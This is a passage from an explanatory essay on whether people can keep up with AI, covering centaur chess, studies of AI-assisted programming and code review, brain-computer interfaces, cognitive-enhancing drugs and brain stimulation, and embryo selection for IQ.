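Chess shows what happens to a human-machine team as the machine improves. In 1998, former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which players used a chess program, or engine, to extend their own analysis. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed teams any mixture of people and engines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reports that three grandmasters with computer support eliminated all but one of their mainly computer opponents, and that the exception, ZackS, won the tournament.

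ZackS was two American amateurs running three computers. In an essay quoted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years, checking their moves against the choices of a stronger engine from 2013. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for agreement with that engine, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. These results suggest that teams were roughly level with engines and perhaps slightly ahead. Shoresh (2024) makes a stronger claim in *Modeling the Centaur*,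 writing that these teams outperformed the best humans and the best machines alone.

The advantage didn't last. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person's job had usually been to decide which engine to follow when several disagreed. For years the engines were so strong that this no longer made sense. Newer engines differ enough to make the choice useful again, but now a program makes it. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* explains that a weaker partner becomes a liability because, as the machine's moves get better, a person has fewer chances to improve them but can still spoil them. The review also describes evidence that once strong engines were involved, ordinary chess skill predicted tournament results less well, and skill at selecting and tuning engines began to matter.

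Shoresh tested whether human judgement could still add anything to a superhuman chess engine. He combined Maia, a network that imitates human players, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. The combination had the potential to play considerably better than either alone. But a network he trained to recognise which of the two had the advantage did this better than a chess expert, so the combination could benefit from human-style moves without a human choosing them.

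Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and commonly use engines, offers the best remaining case that people using AI can stay level with AI alone. Edwards (2023), a world correspondence champion, argues that when an engine rates several moves almost equally, a person does better to study how grandmasters handled similar positions and follow a plan than to accept the engine's top choice. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* goes further and calls a person with a dedicated machine, endgame tables and a deep library of openings the strongest player on the planet, but it offers only an argument for this, with no match results. Edwards also describes how hard it has become to win. If strong engines let both sides avoid losing, a person with an engine can be level with an engine alone partly because neither side can get ahead.

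People can also augment their own abilities by learning from machines. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes an experiment in which researchers extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and taught them to four elite grandmasters, whose performance improved. The players keep what they learned when the computer is off, but they are still far weaker than the program.

### Programmers and AI researchers

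In programming, people have recently gained a great deal from AI, and the limits of those gains are visible too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools that the authors studied, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, developers produced:

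- 17.3 times as many lines of code
- 2.8 times as many commits, or saved sets of changes (a rise of 180%)
- 2.5 times as many pull requests, which propose changes for others to review
- 1.5 times as many projects
- 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that users receive

The gains shrink at each stage because people still review the code and manage the releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. Below 1, even an unlimited supply of AI code would raise the final output by only a limited amount. Amdahl's law gives a similar picture, since a 17-fold speed-up of about a quarter of the work makes the whole 1.3 times faster. (This is a rough analogy, because lines of code are a poor measure of work.)

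These results show that the person's share of the work limits the team, but they do not show that AI would do better alone, because the study did not include AI working without people. Some of the limits would also apply to AI working alone. In four large app marketplaces, developers launched more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. It is unclear whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them. An AI that released apps by itself would also have to wait for users.

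A company can get past the human limit by having people do less of the work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average developer's monthly output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests, a factor of 2.09. The paper's more conservative estimate, which removes the effect of changes across the whole company, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates.

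The number of pull requests grew about twice as fast as the number of people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. This is the checking problem in Gustafson's escape, and the firm solved it by giving much of the checking to AI. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. That favours AI working alone, since people reviewed a smaller share of the changes without obvious harm. But reversals are a crude measure that can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

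Code made with AI also gets little visible human review in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though some maintainers may have read the code without recording it. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

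Stronger recent evidence for teams of people and AI comes from AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, but people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

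OpenAI measured its own systems and used an AI classifier to judge success. The count of interventions doesn't show how long they took or whether the agent would have failed without them. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. It also lists computing power as a limit, which would apply to an AI working alone too. Success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would work under human supervision, which would leave people with an even smaller share of the work.

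## How much can a brain implant add to a healthy person?

People who work with an AI through a screen spend some of their time reading and typing, and a brain implant might shorten that time. Brain-computer interfaces already turn paralysed people's brain activity into words and cursor movements. To help someone who can speak and type, an implant would have to be faster than speech or hand movements, or do something the person can't do at all.

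### How an implant turns brain activity into words

Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He is paralysed, and few people can understand his speech. UC Davis Health (2026) identifies him as the user of a speech implant that Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor*, describe in detail. It works in five steps:

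1. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 tiny electrodes in the part of Harrell's cortex that controls the muscles of speech. Wires run from the arrays to sockets on his skull, and from there to a cart of computers.
2. When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes briefly. The computers measure the voltage at each of the 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second. Every 20 milliseconds they reduce these measurements to two numbers per electrode, one for how often nearby neurons seem to have fired and one for the strength of the signal.
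3. A neural network called the decoder uses these numbers to estimate, every 80 milliseconds, how likely it is that Harrell is trying to make each of the 39 sounds of American English. It learned from examples in which he tried to say sentences on a screen, so the researchers knew which sounds went with which activity.
4. Language models find the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000.
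5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice that resembles Harrell's voice before his illness can read them out.

The decoder took little time to train. According to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, an earlier paper on the same implant, the decoder reached 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary after 30 minutes of attempted speech, and 90.2% accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary after another 1.4 hours.

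The device reads the commands that Harrell's brain sends to his mouth and throat, and he has to attempt each word for the device to decode it. In a healthy person, these commands already produce speech. An implant of this kind therefore replaces a lost function, and would give a healthy person a second way to do something they can already do.

### Why sending information in is harder

A decoder can do well with a small sample of neurons, because many neurons carry overlapping information and a language model can correct mistakes. But a device that writes to the brain has to make the right neurons fire in the right pattern, and researchers have far fewer examples of this to learn from. They can record Harrell's brain activity as he tries to say "cat", but someone who has never learned a fact can't recall it, so there is no pattern to copy.

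Electrodes are crude tools for this job. *Prosthetic connectivity*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), lists several problems. An electrode can excite neurons but may not be able to inhibit them as natural connections do. It sends the same signal to every connection it reaches and releases none of the chemicals that neurons use to communicate. Each electrode may also destroy some neurons when inserted.

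Writing information into the brain is easier where researchers know roughly what the signal should be. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists an upcoming trial of an implant intended to give some visual perception to people with severe vision impairment. Scientists have a starting point for this because they know which parts of the visual cortex correspond to which parts of the visual field, but they have no such map for ideas.

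### What the best implants can do

Harrell used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. That was about eight times as fast as his other options, a head-controlled mouse (6.3 words a minute) and interpreters who had learned to understand him (6.8).

Harrell rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct, counting those he corrected himself, but only 53% were exactly right at the first attempt. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of words right. With the older decoder, he averaged about 31 words a minute with over 99% accuracy when he tried to speak aloud. Mouthing the words silently was faster, at about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. Card and colleagues caution that they studied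 only one person, who needs about 20 minutes of help each day to set up the equipment and can't take it out of the house.

Researchers often state the speed of an interface as its throughput, the information it passes on per second, in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. Harrell's 56 words a minute converts as follows:

- At five characters per word, 56 words a minute is 280 characters a minute, or about 4.7 a second.
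- English letters are fairly predictable from the ones before them. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that each carries only about one bit.
- Harrell's throughput is therefore about 4.7 bits per second.

The answer depends heavily on the second step. If every word in the 125,000-word vocabulary were equally likely, each would carry about 17 bits, and the same speech would come to 16 bits per second. The table is based on one bit per character throughout and on the speeds given earlier for healthy people speaking, reading and typing.

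| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy person reading | 240 | 20 |
| Healthy person speaking | 150 | 12.5 |
| Quick typist | 60 | 5 |
| Harrell's speech implant, average | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink typing, fastest | 40 | 3.3 |
| BrainGate typing, fastest | 22 | 1.8 |

Harrell communicates almost as fast as a quick typist and a little over a third as fast as a healthy speaker. BrainGate, the research programme behind his implant, has also tested an implant for typing. In Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), a participant who attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard reached 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that this participant had a spinal cord injury and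 could still speak. The participant could probably have dictated to a computer several times faster.

Neuralink's users type by imagining finger movements, with ten letters assigned to ten fingers. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's own publications, reports a top speed of 40 words a minute. But Neuralink's strongest results are for moving a cursor. In the usual test, the user clicks on one highlighted square after another in a grid. Harrell reached 2.9 bits per second on a grid of 196 squares, where each choice conveys about 7.6 bits. That is roughly one correct choice every 2.6 seconds.

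According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink says healthy people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second. Several Neuralink users have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. In October 2026 the company announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, which it said was better than most able-bodied people. ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet, notes that nobody has independently checked the comparison.

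This record is the best evidence so far that an implant could outperform a healthy body at something. If it is accurate, the user was between 13% and 42% faster than an average person with a mouse. That is remarkable for someone who is paralysed, but small compared with the hardware advantages of machines. The record also comes from one user on one task, and the fastest mouse users probably exceed the average by a similar margin.

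Paradromics, a rival company, reports much higher numbers. Its *Clinical Study* claims more than 200 bits per second, 10 to 20 times the rate BrainGate or Neuralink have shown in clinical trials, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. It also puts its device 100 to 200 times ahead of that of Synchron, another rival, which places its electrodes inside a blood vessel to avoid open brain surgery. However, the Paradromics benchmark measures how much information the device can collect from brain activity. This matters for future implants, since a device can't pass on more than it collects, but it doesn't show that a person could deliberately produce 200 bits per second.

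Other researchers are trying to restore speech and gesture together. At the University of California, San Francisco, Brosler, Liu and colleagues (*Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, 2026) used a sheet of electrodes on the brain's surface, each recording the combined activity of thousands of neurons. Two paralysed participants controlled a virtual body on a screen by attempting phrases and gestures. A healthy person can combine any sentence with any gesture, but the vocabulary here was tiny, with ten phrases and ten gestures for one participant. When that participant attempted one of each together, the system got 70% of the phrases and 66% of the gestures right, compared with about 9% for guessing.

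The most useful finding is that decoding speech and gestures together can cause interference. Decoders trained on each separately did worse when the participants attempted both. When a participant attempted only one, the decoder for the other responded anyway in 31% of trials for one participant and 76% for the other. The team fixed most of this by including both situations in the training data. But the brain signals for doing two things at once were not the sum of the two separate signals, so each new channel an implant adds may disturb the ones already in use. The system used wires, and NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026) reports that the team will soon test a wireless version.

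### Is the connection what holds people back?

Healthy people can already take in data from computers quickly through their eyes. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that the retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, which has a large visual cortex adapted to interpreting them. He argues that extra data would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless the brain also got better at interpreting it.

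In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated that people's senses take in about a billion bits per second but their behaviour reflects only about 10. A professional typist at 120 words a minute produces 10 bits per second on the conversion used for Harrell, and Zheng and Meister found rates of the same order in tasks as different as playing video games and memorising the order of playing cards. They suggested that Musk could use a telephone instead of a Neuralink implant, because they predicted that a person with the implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second.

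If they are right, a perfect implant would help a healthy person only a little. Suppose an engineer spends a fifth of her working time reading and typing and the rest thinking. By Amdahl's law, an implant that made the reading and typing instant would make her 1.25 times faster. People's writing habits also suggest that the gain would be small. Most people can speak more than twice as fast as they type, and dictation software is cheap, yet people who write for a living still mostly type, probably because they spend more of their time deciding what to write than entering it.

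The cursor results also suggest that the arm is not the main obstacle. Neuralink's implant bypasses the arm, yet its record is close to what people achieve with a mouse. This evidence is weak, because the devices are new and the user must also find each target by eye. In Card and colleagues' study, an ordinary eye tracker beat the implant on large targets, at 2.59 bits per second against 1.67, though the implant was much better on small ones.

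In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the estimate counts deliberate choices and ignores the processing that the brain does without conscious attention, such as keeping the body balanced and adjusting the hand during a movement. This is a good objection to the idea that the whole brain is slow, but it is less relevant to keeping up with AI, which requires people to make deliberate choices faster.

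A low rate of output also doesn't show that a person did little thinking. A chess player who spends half an hour choosing among 30 legal moves conveys about 5 bits, however much calculation led to the choice. The estimate therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a faster link would not make the person's own decisions much faster. An implant might still help if it improved the thinking before the decision.

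Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar view of ordinary interfaces. He doesn't see how a device that only reads the brain could raise intelligence greatly, and he expects feeding text straight into the brain to be much like listening to an audiobook. He thinks an overlay of useful information would not justify brain surgery when glasses could display it. But he suggests two possible exceptions. A person who could adjust a calculation by thought and see the result at once might think in ways that are too laborious now. And some data, such as the internal activity of a powerful neural network, might look like static on a screen but become understandable if it reached the brain through its own fixed channel.

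Neuralink's recent work shows that current implants add little for a healthy person. NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* (2026) describes a prototype that starts an AI agent when the user thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. This could make a great difference to a person who can't speak, but anyone else can give the same instruction aloud.

### Implants that add to thinking

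The best case for brain implants is that they could change how the brain works internally, rather than connect it to a screen. Benson-Tilsen proposes linking distant parts of one brain to each other, which he calls prosthetic connectivity. One set of electrodes would detect when certain neurons fire, and another set elsewhere would stimulate other neurons in response.

He starts from the fact that more than half of the cerebrum, the largest part of the brain, consists of long nerve fibres that link one area to another. The fibres that carry signals fast are thick, so the skull has no room for many more. Wires might carry the same signals in much less space. If evolution limited the number of connections because they take up so much space, adding more could raise intelligence.

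A smaller version of the idea would create links where the brain has almost none. For example, an implant might pass activity from the areas used for abstract thought into the visual cortex, so the person could look for patterns in their own thinking. Benson-Tilsen guesses that tens of thousands of links could be enough for this, whereas adding significantly to existing connections might take millions.

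He calls all of this "pure speculation" and raises most of the objections himself. The corpus callosum, the bundle joining the two halves of the brain, already has over 200 million fibres, so a million new links would add only half a percent. Each link needs at least two electrodes, one to record and one to stimulate, so a million links would need about 8,000 times as many electrodes as Harrell has, and ten thousand links about 80 times as many. The damage from inserting them might outweigh the benefit. The brain may also already make all the connections it can use.

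Even if the method worked, it would address only some of AI's hardware advantages. It could give a person more connections and perhaps help them use their existing neurons better. It would barely affect speed, because by Benson-Tilsen's estimate signals already cross the brain in a few milliseconds, about as long as a neuron needs to recover after firing. A wire could save one or two of these few-millisecond steps, but it wouldn't make the neurons themselves faster.

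Another option is to add neurons outside the skull. Kitamura uses a simple mathematical model to compare implants that connect the brain to computers with brain organoids, which are lab-grown clusters of brain cells. He assumes that a decision is a person's own only if their brain does the processing that settles it. The brain can handle only so much exchange with a computer, which sets a fixed limit on how much of the work can remain the person's own, however powerful the computer is. This applies the bottleneck argument to consent. An organoid would raise the limit because the model counts it as part of the person's brain.

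Kitamura assumes, though, that larger organoids bring a greater risk of changing who the person is. He therefore favours having computers do some of the work so that the organoid can be smaller. The model also assumes that engineers could enlarge organoids without limit, and it includes no experiments. Its premise that AI ability grows exponentially makes the strategy look difficult. Ten doublings after AI reached human level, a person relying on an organoid alone would need one with the capacity of about a thousand brains. It is hard to see how the original person would still be making the decisions.

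Light might overcome some of the weaknesses of electrodes. In optogenetics, scientists give chosen neurons a gene from an alga that makes them respond to light, and can then switch those neurons on or off without directly affecting their neighbours. Karl Deisseroth, who shared the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for this work, told reporters that light could in principle do the job of electricity in today's interfaces, though this "probably will take a little time to build" (Inside BCI, 2026). Patients would need gene therapy as well as a light source. The optogenetic treatment closest to approval is an eye injection that restores some sight to people with an inherited form of blindness. Its maker, Nanoscope Therapeutics, expects the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide on it in the first half of 2027.

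### The unsolved neural code

Horgan's main reply to Koch is that researchers with better tools for stimulating neurons still wouldn't know which neurons to stimulate. In Scientific American, he writes that neuroscientists have too many candidates for the neural code. The brain might store information in how often neurons fire, in their exact timing, in the combined activity of large groups, or in single cells that respond to one particular thing. Koch had told him that the code for hearing differs from the code for smell, partly because the sounds in a word change within a fraction of a second while smells come and go slowly.

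The speech implants show that Horgan's objection has limits. Harrell's works without anyone deciphering the neural code, because a network found a statistical match between brain activity and words. There are also signs that some patterns carry over from one brain to another. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink transferred a decoder from one participant to another, kept 99% of it unchanged, and got better results than with the second person's existing decoder. Neuralink ran this test itself, on a single pair of people.

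But these successes all involve reading movements from the brain, where researchers can ask for a particular action and check the result. Koch hopes to write skills and facts into the brain. Bostrom doubts that simple copying could do this, because each brain develops its own way of representing what it knows, so a pattern copied from one person's brain may mean nothing in another's. Horgan's objection is strongest when applied to writing knowledge into the brain, and the progress since he wrote does little to answer it.

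The best reply comes from Koch himself, who told Horgan that brains are "amazingly adaptive" and can invent new codes when they need them. If so, engineers might not need to know the code, because the brain could learn to interpret whatever signal the implant supplied. People with cochlear implants already learn to understand speech from a crude electrical version of sound. This makes new senses plausible but gives less reason to expect faster thinking, since learning to use the new signal would take time and the brain would process it with the same neurons.

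### Has any trial enhanced a healthy person?

No published trial appears to have used a brain implant to raise a healthy person above their normal level. Every human trial that Neuralink lists is for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision impairment. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports Neuralink's announcement that the FDA has allowed its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. The trial follows work with more than 30 participants, and people with ALS may be eligible. Researchers have tested memory implants in the hippocampus in patients who already had electrodes in their brains for epilepsy, and DARPA's programme for able-bodied users sought to avoid surgery.

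Surgeons start with patients because patients have more to gain than healthy people. Without the implant, Harrell could communicate at about 7 words a minute. A healthy person would face the risks of brain surgery for a device that produces words little more than a third as fast as they can already speak.

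## How far can genes, drugs and stimulation raise human intelligence?

Drugs, genetic changes and stimulation through the skull would not require a healthy person to have surgery. They also act on the brain's own tissue, so any ability they add plainly belongs to the person. But natural selection has worked on that tissue for millions of years, so anyone who proposes a simple improvement has to explain why people don't already have it.

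### Algernon's law

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded MIRI, gave the best-known statement of this problem in *Algernon's Law* (1996): "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, who becomes a genius through surgery but whose mind later fails.

Mutations constantly produce small changes in brains. If one of them had made people much cleverer without any drawback, its carriers would probably have left more descendants, and by now almost everyone would have it. So a simple change that would still make a big difference today probably has a drawback, like the extra sensitivity to pain in Tsien's fast-learning mice.

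Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives a more careful version of this argument, which holds only if evolution could have made the change and intelligence helped people reproduce. If either condition fails, an improvement without a tradeoff may still be available.

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn the same idea into a test. For any proposed enhancement, they ask why humans have not already evolved it. A proposal with a good answer deserves more confidence than one without, and they describe several kinds of good answer.

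Evolution may have left room to raise intelligence because the environment has changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that needed more energy could lead to starvation, but most people in rich countries now have easy access to enough calories. The birth canal also limited the size of babies' heads, and caesarean sections have loosened that limit. A treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in the womb or in infancy might therefore have been harmful on balance for hunter-gatherers but beneficial now. No such treatment exists, and its effect could be modest. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) puts the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4, so size accounts for only about 16% of the variation in cognitive ability between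 people.

Another answer is that evolution had no way to produce the improvement, just as no animal can grow a silicon chip. Some mutations help only in combination and are harmful alone, so selection removes them before they can combine. Other improvements are still spreading. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it, which is about 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. They warn against using this answer too freely, because if evolution could have produced the same ability by some other means, we still have to explain why it didn't.

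People also want things that evolution did not select for. Contraception is a clear example, because people find it useful even though it reduces their chances of passing on their genes. Similarly, someone might accept a change that made them better at mathematics but worse at tracking animals.

The law therefore counts most heavily against a pill that adjusts chemicals the brain already uses, because evolution could have adjusted them too, and least against wires and computers. Yudkowsky wrote that the law "can be outwitted, but it can't be outwitted by accident", and never meant it as an absolute barrier like the speed of light.

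### Drugs for focus and wakefulness

The drugs that healthy people most often take to think better are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), amphetamines and modafinil. Methylphenidate raises levels of dopamine, a signalling chemical involved in motivation, by blocking the protein that clears it from the gaps between neurons. Amphetamine also blocks this protein and makes neurons release more dopamine. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe to keep people awake, affects dopamine and several other chemicals in ways researchers understand less well.

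*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of people who were not sleep-deprived. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no effect. Methylphenidate produced larger gains in recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42).

IQ scores have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 15 points. If the drugs raised IQ by as much as they raised these test results, modafinil would add about 2 points and methylphenidate about 3, for as long as the dose lasted. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because the studies did not measure IQ. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) found a similarly small effect, 0.10, across 19 trials. It also found no significant difference between 100 and 200 milligrams,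 so a higher dose does not seem to help more.

Some earlier estimates were much higher. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, cites a pooled effect of 1.4 for methylphenidate, several times the effect Roberts and colleagues found with more studies. It still concludes that caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil work no better than computer training, exercise or sleep.

Most of these trials used short tests of one ability, and real work is harder. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults a puzzle in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items a knapsack could carry, given each item's weight and value. There are so many possible combinations that random guessing rarely succeeds. Each person took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart.

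People found the best load for the knapsack about half the time, with or without a drug, but the loads they settled for on the drugs were worth slightly less. On methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, they worked longer and moved more items in and out, but each move achieved less. Their first full knapsack was also closer to a random choice. People who had been unusually efficient on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. The study was small and tested single doses, but it plausibly explains why users believe in these drugs, since people who feel motivated and work longer may assume they are also thinking better.

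Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, tested the drug in conditions closer to student life. Seventy-five students read four short texts and took an exam on them the next day. Some took 20 milligrams of methylphenidate before studying, some took it before the exam, and some took only placebos. The differences between the groups' scores could easily have been due to chance, but with about 25 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit. Students who took the drug just before the exam scored 40.9 points on average and the placebo group 37.8, a gap of about a third of the typical spread in scores. That gap is at least as large as the average effect Roberts and colleagues found.

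The case for drugs is stronger for endurance, one of AI's hardware advantages. The pooled results come only from rested people, but modafinil does help tired people stay awake. However, Bostrom and Sandberg use caffeine and modafinil as examples of enhancements that do not pass their test. Sleep does more than save energy, and researchers do not fully understand its other functions, so someone who gives it up may lose something they can't identify.

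Future drugs might do more than raise dopamine levels. Benson-Tilsen suggests looking for signalling molecules that switch on whole programmes of brain development, much as one hormone can set off many changes in the body. A drug that did this might give adults back a child's ability to learn. He says that he has not looked into the idea enough to know if it makes sense, and that childhood learning may depend on connections that the brain later prunes permanently.

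### Stimulation and training

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp, making the neurons underneath slightly more or less likely to fire. The equipment is cheap enough for people to build at home. If it reliably made them more intelligent, it would be close to the easy augmentation people would need to match AI's hardware advantages.

The evidence that brain stimulation improves cognition is poor. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues reviewed the experiments on healthy people and found that a single session had no reliable effect on cognition. Some individual studies have reported gains, but with accompanying losses. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh in which stimulating one brain area helped people learn new numerical material but made them worse at using it automatically.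 Stimulating another area had the opposite effects. Yudkowsky expected this kind of trade-off, in which one ability takes resources from another. It may still suit someone who needs only one of the two abilities.

Magnetic stimulation, which Koch also thought inadequate, uses a coil outside the head to make current flow in the brain. Benson-Tilsen guesses that it might remove whatever keeps people from thinking at their best, but he doubts that it would raise their peak, because people sometimes reach that peak without stimulation.

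Unlike implants, brain training is safe and anyone can do it, but people mostly improve only at the exercises they practise. In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues had more than 11,000 people practise mental exercises online for six weeks. The participants improved at the exercises but barely improved at other tests, even closely related ones. In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues pooled experiments on one demanding memory exercise and found a gain on reasoning tests equivalent to 3 or 4 IQ points. But in 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found no convincing gain in intelligence in studies that gave the comparison group something equally engaging to do. Benson-Tilsen considers brain training, smart drugs and several other popular methods to be weak.

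### Choosing among embryos

Genetic methods use existing differences between people. Thousands of common variants each have a tiny association with intelligence. Natural selection has been too weak to spread all the helpful ones or remove all the slightly harmful ones, so Algernon's law doesn't rule out improvement here.

Researchers find these variants by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people with their test results or years of schooling. They add up a person's variants, weighted by the strength of each association, to get a polygenic score. A fertility clinic can read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo, calculate each embryo's score and transfer the one with the highest.

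How much the parents gain depends on how many embryos they have and how accurate the score is. A simple formula gives the expected gain over choosing at random:

gain in IQ points = i × 15 × r / √2

Here r is the correlation between the score and IQ, and r² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score predicts. The formula divides by √2 because embryos with the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. The remaining quantity, i, is how far the best of a group is above the group's mean on average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

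If a couple has ten embryos and the score predicts 5% of the differences in IQ, then r is the square root of 0.05, or 0.224, and 15 × 0.224 / √2 is 2.37. Multiplying by 1.54 gives an expected gain of about 3.6 points. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| Embryos | Score predicts 5% | Score predicts 12% | Score predicts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
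| 10 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 18.8 |

Benson-Tilsen cites a published score that predicts more than 12%. The last column shows roughly the gain parents could expect if scientists knew the effect of every variant and those separate effects together explained half of the differences between people. Choosing from 100 embryos instead of ten raises the gain by only about 63%, and a score that predicts four times as much only doubles the gain. Few couples get even ten usable embryos, and if the best one fails to implant, they have to use the next best.

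Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated the optimistic figures in the last column in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed near-complete knowledge of the genetics and estimated a gain of 24.3 points for the best of a thousand embryos. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Ehud Karavani and colleagues used the genetic scores available in 2019 and estimated a gain of about 2.5 points. They also tested a similar score for height on 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of them. Many parents could therefore choose the wrong embryo even if the average gain were a few points.

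Companies now sell embryo screening for IQ anyway. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported that staff at the American start-up Heliospect Genomics had told undercover researchers that its screening could add more than six IQ points. By 2025 Nucleus Genomics was offering embryo reports with IQ predictions for about $6,000, and Herasight charged up to $50,000. Shai Carmi, a geneticist who worked on the 2019 study, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that parents could expect an average gain of three or four points. A gain of six points is possible under the formula, but it requires a good polygenic score and at least ten embryos.

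Even the formula may overstate the gain from embryo selection. Patrick Turley and colleagues gave several reasons in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. Scores partly reflect family background, since parents who pass on certain variants may also provide more books and better schools. That part can't help a couple choose between their embryos, which would all grow up in the same home. If it accounted for half of a score's 12%, the gain from ten embryos would fall from 5.7 points to 4.0. Scores also work much less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants, who were mostly of European descent. And variants linked to more education are also linked to a higher risk of bipolar disorder, which may be an example of the hidden drawbacks that Algernon's law predicts.

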